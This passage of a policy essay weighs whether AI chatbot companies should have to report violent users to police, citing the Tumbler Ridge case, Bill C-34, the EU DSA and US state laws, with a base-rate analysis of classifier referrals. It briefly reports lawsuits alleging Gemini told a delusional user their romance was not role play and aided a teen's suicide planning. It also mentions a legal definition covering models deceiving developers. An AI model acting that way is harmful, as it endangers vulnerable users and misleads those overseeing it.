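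The proposal's choice between the police and a crisis team is sensible, because some people who write about shooting others are suicidal, and an armed officer at the door can make things worse. But the letters are requests with no legal force, and the news agency's account of them includes no definition of a "serious" threat. The prosecutors complain that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI does have a published rule on notifying the police, but the company decides what qualifies.

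The B.C. government (2026) wants legislation and has asked for Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for credible risks. A common threshold would at least stop the decision to report a dangerous person from depending on which company's chatbot they used.

### Laws that already require reports

Two laws already cover some misuse by users. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaged in illegal activity must act, for example by warning, restricting or suspending the user. It must also keep records and report to the relevant authorities.

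Article 14 sets no minimum level of danger, so it covers both a threat to kill a neighbour and an illegal political essay. In a country that punishes dissent, a duty to report illegal activity includes a duty to report dissidents. A democratic legislature could avoid this by limiting the duty to named crimes against people's lives and safety. It would need such a limit because every country's criminal law contains offences that few people would want an AI company to report.

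The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to such a limit. Article 18 applies when a hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. The service must "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them the relevant information it has. If it cannot tell which state is concerned, it can inform the authorities where it is established or Europol, the EU's police agency. The Act also forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor.

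This is close to the duty British Columbia wishes OpenAI had had. A suspicion is enough, and the threat need not be imminent or aimed at a named victim. But it is unclear whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the Act defines as a service that stores information provided by users at their request.

A consumer app such as ChatGPT arguably qualifies, because it saves the user's messages and files so that the user can return to them. The model's answers are harder to fit the definition, since the user doesn't provide them, but a threat normally appears in what the user wrote. An API is a weaker candidate, because a provider that keeps requests for 30 days to look for abuse stores them for its own purposes, not at anyone's request. A provider could also argue that its service is to generate text and that storage is incidental. Lawmakers could end the uncertainty by naming chatbots in Article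 18.

The newer laws on AI incidents mostly concern failures of the model or its safeguards, or harm that has already happened, so they are less relevant than they sound.

| Law | What the provider must report | To whom | A user who is planning a shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, Article 14 | A user's illegal activity that it discovers | The relevant authorities | Covered if the planning is itself illegal |
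| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | A suspected crime that threatens life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | Covered if the chatbot is a hosting service |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, after harm has occurred | AI regulators | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents, within 72 hours | The state | Not covered |

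The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that has directly or indirectly led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. If ChatGPT indirectly contributed to the deaths in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the shooting would arguably have qualified had it happened in Europe. But there would have been nothing to report in June 2025, because nobody had been hurt yet.

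California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which can be the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents too narrowly to create a general duty to report dangerous users. The definition covers only stolen model weights or loss of control that causes injury, a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

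SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The harm must also come about in particular ways, such as through expert help with a biological weapon or a serious crime that the model commits with no meaningful human oversight. The Tumbler Ridge shooting meets neither condition, because the shooter killed eight people and wounded 27 with ordinary firearms that she fired herself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a shorter reporting deadline but is also aimed at catastrophes.

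Both state laws leave out most of the misuse that providers see. Neither would normally cover a customer who writes scam texts through his bank's assistant, a hacker who steals a hospital's records or a man who threatens to kill his former wife. The legislators were worried about what powerful models might do, and they left ordinary crime to criminal law, which rarely requires a company to report a customer.

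### Where the line could go

US law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material but not to search for it, which shows that a reporting duty is workable. A duty to report threats could have the same structure, but it would be harder to apply, because an illegal image is normally itself evidence of a crime, while a violent message may be a joke, a story or an expression of fear. Legislators would have to decide which event triggers the duty.

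The duty could start when a reviewer concludes that a user poses a serious threat to someone's life. This follows Lior's proposal and respects the reviewer's judgement. If the families' account is correct, the duty would have applied in June 2025, and OpenAI's executives could not lawfully have overruled their staff. This limit on executives is the best reason to prefer a duty to a voluntary policy. They should not have the final say, because a company that reports a user risks bad publicity, angry customers and having to admit that people read private chats, while the harm from silence falls mostly on strangers.

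But if OpenAI's account is correct, the same duty would have changed nothing, because the company concluded that the threshold had not been met. A provider could also avoid the duty by training its reviewers to write cautious conclusions. To discourage this, the law could require providers to record why they did not report a user they banned for violence, and let a regulator inspect a sample of those decisions.

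A firmer rule would require providers to report everyone they ban for planning or threatening violence. It would probably have covered Van Rootselaar on either version of events, and executives could not easily argue that it didn't apply. It would also send the authorities the names of many people who were writing a tasteless story or testing what the chatbot would say. Providers might respond by banning fewer people, which would leave some dangerous users with access.

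The reviewer's conclusion is the better trigger for a first law, with inspections to check that companies apply it honestly. The law should not require the threat to be imminent, because Poddar waited two months and Van Rootselaar eight. It should require providers to report within a day and include the relevant messages, so the authorities can judge them for themselves. Reports should go to one national office with staff who can choose between the police and a crisis team, since a small-town police station may not know how to handle a report from an AI company.

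The case for extending such a duty to other misuse is weaker. A direct warning usually helps the target of hacking more than a police report does, though a national cyber-response team could help when the provider cannot tell who the target is. Reporting an employee to the police for pasting a patient's notes into a chatbot would be absurd. The answer is less clear for fraud. The provider should usually tell the deployer first, but if the deployer is running the fraud, the police may be the only useful people to tell.

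## The case against a duty, and for published thresholds

Some people who have thought hard about the Tumbler Ridge shooting do not want a legal duty to report, even for threats of violence. One of them is Robert Diab, who teaches law at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, the province where the shooting took place. He takes this position in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, an essay for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank.

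### Fragments without a history

Diab accepts that Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet companies to report child pornography on their systems. But he thinks AI companies are in a different position, because they would have to interpret what somebody wrote and predict what that person will do.

People write about violence for many reasons, such as drafting a crime novel, playing out a video-game scene or letting off steam about their boss. Software can find the violent words, but it struggles to tell which ones signal a real danger, and an AI company usually has only the chat to go on. Health professionals find this hard too, even though they look at a person's intent, capability and inclination, and may know about a psychiatric history, a criminal record or a gun in the house.

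Diab's main example is Tumbler Ridge itself. Police had gone to the shooter's home several times on mental-health calls, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had also seized guns from the home, and their lawful owner, who was not the shooter, petitioned to get them back. As far as Diab can tell, OpenAI knew none of this. He suggests that the failure may have been in mental-health care and crisis services, and that governments should look there first.

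He also expects a duty to produce too many reports. A company that risks punishment for failing to report a killer, but risks nothing by reporting a novelist, will report whenever it is in doubt. The police, already overloaded with digital evidence, would then have to find the missing context for each case themselves.

Diab is right that a chat rarely shows whether its author has a gun. But the police's greater knowledge is also a reason to send them reports. An officer who knew about the hospital stays and the seized guns could have inferred more from a user's chats about gun violence than OpenAI's reviewers could. The officer might still have done nothing, since the earlier warnings had not prevented the attack.

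A company sometimes sees more than fragments. ChatGPT refused this user so often that her record contained far more than one angry remark, though it wasn't enough to predict what she would do next.

How much over-reporting a duty causes depends on how legislators write it. If a company breaks the law every time it misses a dangerous user, Diab's prediction is very plausible. If the duty begins only when a reviewer has concluded that a user poses a serious threat, the company breaks it only by ignoring its own conclusion. This narrower duty would reduce over-reporting but might not eliminate it, because reviewers might reach that conclusion more readily if they knew a court could read their notes after a killing.

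### Private messages without a warrant

The civil-liberties objection would remain even if companies could predict violence perfectly. Luke Neilson, vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, raises it in an Epoch Times article criticising Bill C-34, a proposed law to regulate chatbots. Police normally need a judge's approval to read someone's private messages, but they can read them without it if a company hands them over on its own initiative.

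Neilson points out that the Supreme Court of Canada recognises a reasonable expectation of privacy in electronic messages, even when another company stores them. He fears that vague duties and large fines will push AI companies to report doubtful cases to the police "out of an abundance of caution". If the bill passes, he says, Canadians should act as though a company or the police were monitoring their conversations with AI.

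A judge considering a warrant decides whether the police have good grounds and how much they need to see. When a company makes a referral, its own reviewer decides both, and the user may never find out. The absence of a judge matters least when someone's life is in immediate danger and there is no time to find one. It matters more as the threshold for referral falls, because a lower threshold brings in more people who have done nothing wrong and were not going to.

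A company can partly answer the objection by withholding the messages until a court orders their release, as Anthropic did in San Francisco. But until then, officers cannot check for themselves whether a message was a joke.

### Voluntary standards or a screening body

Diab wants governments to draw up voluntary standards with AI companies, police and health professionals. He regards an agreement from March 2026 as a model. Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI, met Altman, who promised a direct line to the RCMP. OpenAI also agreed to work with experts in privacy, mental health and policing on how it identifies high-risk cases, and to review old cases under its new rules. Diab wants the federal and provincial governments to negotiate similar agreements with the other large providers.

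Clinicians and police officers could probably improve a company's criteria, and a company that faces no fine has less reason to report every doubtful case. But its reviewers would still be reading the same messages without knowing the user's history. A voluntary standard also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. OpenAI had a voluntary threshold in June 2025, and decided for itself that the shooter's account did not meet it.

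Some commentators have proposed a compromise, in which companies would report to an independent body of trained threat assessors, who would read each report and pass on only those that deserved police attention. Canada already has an agency that does this with banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Diab grants that such a body could reduce over-reporting and would be more accountable than a private company. He still rejects it because it would depend on companies continuously scanning millions of private conversations, and because its assessors would still be judging people's words without knowing the writer's circumstances.

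The point about scanning applies equally to Diab's own proposal, because OpenAI cannot report a high-risk case to the RCMP, even voluntarily, unless it has found one. Large providers already scan conversations to enforce their own rules, so anyone who objects to scanning should object to that current practice, whether or not a duty is added.

His point about context is better, and the answer to it depends on what the assessors could look up. If they could check for a firearms licence or recent police calls, they would have much of the history that the company lacks. But a new agency would then hold private conversations and police records about many people who had committed no crime, so it would need strict rules on deleting them. If the assessors couldn't look anything up, they would have better training than the company's reviewers but only the same text to judge. Either way, urgent threats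 would need to go directly to the police, because an extra review takes time.

### What Bill C-34 would require

Canada's government has chosen a different approach in *Bill C-34* (2026), the Safe Social Media Act, which had its first reading in the House of Commons on 10 June, four months after the shooting. The bill would regulate large social media and chatbot services and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to write rules and check that companies follow them. Reports about dangerous users would go straight from the company to the police, without the Commission screening them.

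Section 51 requires a chatbot to break off the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being.

Section 51 requires a company to direct the user to a crisis service, but not to send the service anything, so the user can still decide not to call. Neilson reads the section more broadly, as requiring companies to refer conversations to crisis services, and suspects that the police could count as one. His argument that the section requires software to check every conversation is stronger. Section 12 frees companies from any general duty to search for harmful content, but a chatbot cannot interrupt a suicidal user unless software checks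 what the user wrote. The software could do this while producing the reply, without any employee reading the chat.

Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is much wider than OpenAI's test of an "imminent and credible" risk, since a suspicion is enough and the attack could be a year away. The Commission could recommend a stricter test within those limits, and it must take privacy and freedom of expression into account. It could also respond to Neilson by advising companies to withhold transcripts until a judge has approved their release.

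Section 58 requires each regulated chatbot company to submit a "digital safety plan" to the Commission and publish it. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to tell the police about a possible killer. If the company has notified the police, the plan must also give the number of notifications, the name of each police force and the circumstances.

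The public would see less than the Commission. The published plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could harm a criminal investigation. A company may also leave out trade secrets and confidential technical information, and some would probably argue that their detailed criteria qualify.

Suppose a reviewer reads a user's detailed plan to attack a school, and the company decides not to call the police. Under Bill C-34, the chatbot should have interrupted the user and offered live help, and the company's next safety plan must set out any criteria it applied. If both requirements are met, the company breaks no rule by staying silent. A company with no criteria could comply by saying so in its plan. The bill creates a duty to publish a threshold, but leaves the decision to report with the company.

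Section 52 could change this later. It requires companies to adopt any measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and its wording does not clearly rule out a regulation that makes them call the police. The drafters probably did not intend one, since they dealt with the police separately in section 17 and used "should" there. Parliament could settle the question by adding one sentence, and Canadians on either side have reason to ask for it.

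### Fines, guidance and the bill's progress

A company that breaks the Act could have to pay up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, from GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, gives a maximum of C$20 million or 5%. The bill has a separate list of offences, which probably explains the difference. Companies can defend themselves by proving they exercised due diligence.

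These fines are for breaking the Act, its regulations or the Commission's orders. A company could be fined for failing to submit a safety plan or for misleading the Commission, but not simply for ignoring the section 17 guidelines, which are advice. Neilson's fear that fines will drive companies to report false alarms is therefore overstated. It has some basis, because a company may not want to defy a regulator that can fine it for other things, and after a killing the victims' lawyers would quote the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

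The Commission would thus have considerable influence over which conversations reach the police, even without the power to order a report. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* describes testimony in November by OpenMedia, a Canadian digital-rights group that wants the bill amended before it passes. OpenMedia asked Parliament to make the Commission more independent and to build protection for users' rights into the safety plans. Both requests make sense for police notifications, because a government that could pressure the Commission could influence the guidelines, and section 58 as drafted does not require companies to disclose how often they reported someone who turned out to be harmless.

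The bill does not meet British Columbia's request for clear national reporting thresholds. It sets no threshold, leaves the guidelines to a regulator that does not exist yet, and would let companies disregard them.

By early December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee. One day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to start on amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The minister responsible, Marc Miller, told the committee he was "open to amendments", but the government has a majority and can vote down any it dislikes. Most of the argument has been about a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and about the definition of hate, so the rules on contacting the police could easily pass without much scrutiny.

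Passing the bill would not settle how they work. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to the Commission, and gave that count to the committee on 1 December (Geist, 2026, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*). During the October debates, one member of parliament defended the gaps by claiming that filling them would take a 1,500-page bill (Geist, 2026, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) estimated in June that the changes were probably several years away even if Parliament moved quickly.

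The bill does not yet fully specify which chatbots the law will cover. It defines them as websites or apps that are open to the public in Canada and can simulate a lasting human relationship, such as friendship or therapy, but regulations will set the number of users above which the duties apply. ChatGPT would almost certainly qualify. A provider that only supplies a model to other businesses through an API probably would not, so the public would learn little from the bill about what such a provider does when it finds misuse in a deployer's traffic.

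### American laws on crisis referrals

Some American states have taken a similar approach to suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to "companion" chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. It excludes bots that only do customer service, such as a bank's assistant. An operator must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that includes referring the user to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline, and must publish details of the protocol on its website.

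From July 2027, operators must also report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year. The reports must not identify users, and the office will publish the data. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has had an AI companion law since November 2025, which also requires crisis referrals but doesn't require operators to report a yearly count.

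Neither state's law requires an operator to tell the police anything, and neither covers a user who threatens only other people. Canada's section 51 is broader on that point. California will collect data on how often chatbots referred users to a hotline, but nothing about calls to the police. Canada would collect the number of calls to the police, though section 58 does not expressly require companies to report the number of crisis referrals.

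| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must do | What the police receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill C-34, section 51 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone | Interrupt the chat and direct the user to live human help | Nothing |
| Bill C-34, section 17 | Grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Nothing binding; the Commission advises when to notify the RCMP | Whatever the company chooses to send |
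| Bill C-34, section 58 | A period set by regulation | Publish any criteria for contacting the police and the number of notifications | Nothing |
| California's SB 243 | A user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer the user to a crisis service and report a yearly count to the state | Nothing |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | A suspected crime that threatens life or safety | Inform the police or judicial authorities | The relevant information the company has |

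### What a published threshold could change

If a provider published its threshold, users could learn in advance when it might disclose a private conversation. Few users read policies, and the Florida woman who treated AI as a diary might not have read this one. But a short rule that journalists can quote is more likely to reach people than a clause that allows a company to share data when "reasonably necessary".

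Publishing thresholds would also let outsiders check a company's decision against its own rule. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this for the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, because it had not published its detailed criteria. Under Bill C-34, the Commission could compare a decision with the criteria the company had submitted. A company that described criteria it did not use would risk a fine for misleading the Commission, so the plan would have some force even though reporting would stay voluntary.

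A legal duty to publish would be fairer than leaving the choice to each company. At present, a company that publishes a careful policy runs more legal risk than a rival that publishes nothing, and a duty on every company would remove the rival's advantage. But the words "if any" in section 58 undermine this, because the easiest way to comply is to have no criteria. Parliament should delete those words and require every regulated chatbot company to have criteria.

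But publishing a threshold does not ensure it is a good one. A company could announce that it calls the police only if a user names a victim, a weapon and a date, and could then lawfully ignore nearly all dangerous users. If OpenAI's account of the case is right, the company would not have reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter even if it had published its old threshold in full.

The yearly number would also be hard to interpret. If one company made 40 notifications and another made 4,000, the second might have more users, more dangerous users or reviewers who are quicker to report. To tell which, the Commission would need to know how many users each company reviewed for violence, how many it banned without telling the police, and what the police found. Section 58 requires none of this information, though the Commission could add it by regulation. Companies could easily collect all of it except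 the police findings, which they would have only if the police reported back.

Some users would read the published threshold and word their threats to stay below it. Companies can limit this by publishing what they treat as a serious threat while keeping secret how their software detects one. Many people who make threats are angry or ill and do not study the rules, so companies would probably miss few additional threats.

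Published thresholds are least useful to deployers and victims. Bill C-34's rules on notifications concern violence and the police, and would not help a hospital whose stolen password turns up in a hacker's request, or a bank whose customer is writing scam texts. Diab's argument against a duty doesn't apply to those cases either, because a provider can tell a hospital that a criminal has its password without predicting what anyone will do.

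## How often a warning would be right

The owner of a password can often find out the same day whether a warning that it was stolen is right, but it is much harder to establish whether a user reported for planning an attack really is planning one. How often such reports are right also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of all users who are planning an attack. If that share is tiny, even a very accurate system will flag mostly innocent people, because they far outnumber the people planning attacks.

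### A worked example

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,200 of those users, or one in a million, are planning an attack. A classifier checks everyone's messages, catches 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

The classifier flags about 1,190 planners and about 1.2 million people who are planning nothing, so about one flag in a thousand is right.

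Employees then read every flagged conversation. They keep 90% of the true flags, or about 1,070 people, and 1% of the false ones, or about 12,000 harmless people. The company refers all of them to the police, so about 8% of its referrals are right.

The calculation is easier to follow as odds. Before any check, the odds that a user is planning an attack are one to a million. A planner is 990 times as likely as anyone else to be flagged (99% divided by 0.1%), and a true flag is 90 times as likely as a false one to pass review (90% divided by 1%). Multiplying one in a million by 990 and then by 90 gives odds of about 0.09 to 1, or a roughly 8% chance that a flag that passes review is right.

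Whether 8% is good enough depends on what the police do next. Twelve phone calls would be well worth making to find one person who is planning a massacre, but twelve armed raids would not be justified, and an officer or an innocent user might get hurt in one of the eleven mistaken ones. The police would also have to handle 12,000 mistaken referrals from a single week.

### How the result moves

The table changes the example one or two numbers at a time. All the results are rounded.

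| Change to the example | Right referrals | Wrong referrals | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 | 12,000 | 8% |
| One user in 100,000 is planning an attack | 10,700 | 12,000 | 47% |
| One user in ten million is planning an attack | 107 | 12,000 | 0.9% |
| The classifier catches only 50% of planners | 540 | 12,000 | 4% |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of other users | 1,070 | 1,200 | 47% |
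| The classifier wrongly flags 1% of other users | 1,070 | 120,000 | 0.9% |
| Reviewers keep 0.1% of false flags | 1,070 | 1,200 | 47% |
| Reviewers keep only half of true flags | 590 | 12,000 | 5% |
| The classifier catches 50% of planners and wrongly flags 0.001% of other users | 540 | 120 | 82% |
| The service has 120 million users | 107 | 1,200 | 8% |

The classifier already catches nearly all planners, so catching more of them barely improves the share of flags that are right. Cutting false flags by a factor of ten raises that share from 8% to 47%. A company can therefore make its referrals much more reliable by flagging only the most blatant cases, but it will miss more planners. The strict classifier, whose flags are right 82% of the time, misses 660 of the 1,200 planners.

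The example probably overstates how well reviewers would do. It assumes they can easily dismiss the classifier's mistakes, but the innocent conversations that a classifier wrongly flags tend to be the ones that look most like real threats. Lior also warns that human oversight of other technologies has proved fragile over time. An employee who reads a thousand false alarms for every real one may start to skim.

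### Measured error rates

The example's invented error rate of 0.1% falls between the figures reported for two real systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers tested classifiers that block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic for the successor system.

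But those rates are per conversation or request, while the example is about numbers of people. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and its errors were unrelated, about 5% of people who had fifty conversations in a week would be wrongly flagged at least once.

These classifiers also have an easier task than classifiers of violent intent. An expert can read a request for nerve-agent instructions and tell whether the classifier judged it correctly, but nobody can check a judgment of violent intent just by reading the conversation, because it depends on what the user means to do. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says current models cannot "reliably" tell a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, according to Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026).

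In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 times the rate assumed for attack plans in the example. With the same hypothetical classifier, about 60% of flags would be right before human review and more than 99% after it.

Here, though, a warning counts as right if the conversation contained those signs, and most people who show them will not die by suicide. That is enough to justify showing someone a helpline number, which does little harm if unnecessary, but not sending the police to everyone who shows the signs.

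### What professionals can predict

Diab and Lior point out that even health professionals struggle to predict violence. *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) followed patients from a psychiatric emergency department for six months. Of the patients whom clinicians expected to be violent, 53% were, compared with 36% of a matched group who had not worried the clinicians. The predictions were better than chance overall, but not for female patients.

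Structured questionnaires help somewhat in predicting violence. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined studies of 24,827 people, many of them prisoners or psychiatric patients. Among people rated as a risk by questionnaires designed to predict violence, a median of 41% later became violent. These questionnaires flagged 92% of the people who became violent, but also 64% of those who did not.

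If the reviewers in the example were only that accurate, about one referral in 700 would be right. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because dismissing an obvious joke is easier than deciding which of two convicted offenders will attack somebody. But the assessors in these studies could look up people's histories, and the tools were predicting any violence, which is much more common among the people assessed than a planned massacre is among chatbot users.

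### What the referral figures show

OpenAI told police or other authorities about possible violence on ChatGPT more than 200 times between July and September 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). That is about 15 a week, compared with 13,000 in the example, so OpenAI is far more selective than the imaginary company. OpenAI has not published how many users it screened to find these cases or how many referrals led to an arrest.

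Even without those numbers, the total limits how many planners the referrals can have identified. If there were 1,200 planners, as in the invented example, OpenAI would have missed about 1,000 of them even if every referral had been right. So either very few users are planning attacks, or the company is missing most of those who are.

OpenAI says the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports. One describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who was accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

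His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over what he typed without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators saw only half of the conversation, and a violent sentence can read very differently if the chatbot had just proposed a role play. The disclosure may have rescued a child or been a terrible mistake, but either way this case is weak evidence about the other 200.

Outcomes will remain hard to count even if OpenAI publishes more. Someone the police visit in time may never attack anybody, so a successful referral can look just like a false alarm. The best available measure is what officers find when they check, such as a weapon, a written plan or a teenager's unfinished horror story. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to any particular figures. Police findings would be the most useful thing to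 include.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times as many per quarter as its referrals for violence. This is partly because the law requires these reports, and partly because software can detect known illegal images. OpenAI uses hash matching, which compares an uploaded file with the digital fingerprints of those images and involves no prediction about the person who uploaded it.

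### Thirty-eight flags in five weeks

Software can flag an account many times without anyone at the company knowing. In *Gavalas v. Google*, the father's complaint says Jonathan Gavalas's account was flagged 38 times in five weeks. IBTimes UK describes the flags as "sensitive query" markers. Yet the complaint also says that "no self-harm detection was triggered" and "no human ever intervened" (reported in Angelo, 2026, *Google’s AI chatbot convinced a man they were in love*).

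Both statements could be true if the markers were labels recorded in a log without triggering an alert. The family's lawyer said it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached Google's human reviewers (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*).

Thirty-eight flags are also not 38 independent pieces of evidence, because one story can set off the same classifier repeatedly. Someone who spends every evening writing a thriller about a bomb plot could collect as many. If one user in 10,000 did this, a service with a billion users would have 100,000 such accounts.

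The conversations were much more informative than the number of flags. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* reports the complaint's allegations that Gavalas sent Gemini pictures of knives and filmed himself in tears, telling the chatbot he loved it. He twice drove to a storage centre near Miami's airport, armed with knives, to free what he believed was his AI wife. Google calls the conversation fantasy role play and says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times. But according to the complaint, Gavalas asked Gemini whether it was role play, and it said no.

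Lior argues that the number of flags, together with earlier cases of people harming themselves or others after using chatbots, could support a claim that Google had a duty to protect him. The flags are a good reason for a person to have read the account, but they are weak evidence that Google already knew what was in it. A duty to report every account with 38 flags would also lead to reports about people writing thrillers.

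The court may never decide what the flags meant, because Google asked it in May 2026 to dismiss the case. Google argued that the claims are really about what the chatbot wrote and raise difficult free-speech questions (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026).

In another lawsuit against Google, a single alert was enough because people read it and acted. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) describes a complaint about a 13-year-old in North Carolina who allegedly planned her suicide with Gemini's help. In March 2026 her school's monitoring software flagged a document titled "Funeral" and sent a crisis alert to staff. Her mother, who was away from home, logged into the account and watched her write a suicide note while her father intervened. The complaint says Google's own products sent no alert. No court has tested these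 claims. If the document had been a school essay, the false alarm would have led only to an awkward phone call.

### Why base rates don't settle Tumbler Ridge

Supporters of a duty can rightly reply that the one-in-a-million figure is for a random user, and so was the wrong starting point when OpenAI's employees discussed whether to call the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar. By then, software had flagged her account, people had reviewed it, and the company had found it serious enough to ban.

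Each step in the example sharply raises the chance that a user is planning an attack, from one in a million before the flag to one in a thousand after it and one in twelve after the review. Suppose a specialist team then examines the remaining cases, keeping 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. About 45% of the people left would be planning an attack. Few people would want a company to keep quiet about someone with a 45% chance, or even a one in twelve chance, of being about to commit murder.

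These numbers are still invented, and nobody has published the real ones for the last stage. The public knows about Van Rootselaar's account because she later killed eight people. The public does not know how many other users OpenAI's staff banned for violence and discussed in the same way that year, or how many of those users never hurt anyone. OpenAI could publish the number of such users. The case for calling the police about all of them would be overwhelming if there were five and much weaker if there were 50,000.

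British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). That remains unproven, but the police might have found evidence that OpenAI did not have. In October, US authorities charged a man in Washington State with conspiring with the shooter to plan the attack, according to the Grenada Chronicle. If the charge is true and the two were already in touch in 2025, an investigation might have found their messages.

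### Which observations could bear a strict duty

A strict duty would require a provider to warn or report every time it confirms a specified fact. Such a duty is reasonable only if somebody can check the fact and a mistake does little damage.

| What the provider sees | How somebody can check it | Cost of a false alarm | Could it bear a strict duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stolen access key | The issuer looks up the key | The owner replaces a working key | Yes, to tell the issuer |
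| A known image of child abuse | Software matches the file and a person looks at it | A serious accusation, but mistakes are easy to correct from the file | Yes, to report it to NCMEC, as US law requires |
| A hacking campaign | The target searches its own network records | Some hours of work for security staff | Yes, to tell the target after an investigation |
| Signs of suicide | A trained person talks to the user | Small for a helpline message, larger for a call to family or police | Yes, to offer help, but not to tell others |
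| A violent message | Often nobody can from the chat alone | Police at an innocent person's door, or an arrest | Only after a trained reviewer finds a serious threat |

Keys are the easiest case, as GitHub's programme for exposed keys shows, provided that the provider has evidence of theft.

Hacking campaigns take more work to confirm, but they leave evidence outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. An investigator can therefore check a suspicious chat against a fake website or an internet address in the target's records. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York barred an alleged Chinese cybercrime operation from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams, finding that Google had shown the operation "threatened the security of the internet",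 according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. One suspicious sentence in a chat would almost certainly not have been enough to get that order.

A threat of violence sometimes comes with evidence, such as a photograph of a gun or a named school and a date. A reviewer should give these details a lot of weight, because a provider or the police can check some of them. But many dangerous people will never supply such details, and some of the people who supply all of them will be writing novels. A strict duty to report violent words would therefore be a mistake. A duty to report a trained reviewer's finding of a serious threat is easier to defend, as long as the police first check what they already know about the person and treat the referral as a reason to ask questions.

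## What reporting duties have done in banking

American banks have filed suspicious activity reports with the government since 1996, usually without knowing whether anyone has committed a crime. A bank that sees an odd payment, like an AI provider that reads a worrying message, cannot be sure what the customer intends. The banks' experience is therefore evidence of what happens when companies must report on suspicion.

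### How a suspicious activity report works

Suppose the bank whose customer used its assistant to write scam texts is American, and that six strangers have paid the customer a total of $9,000 this week.

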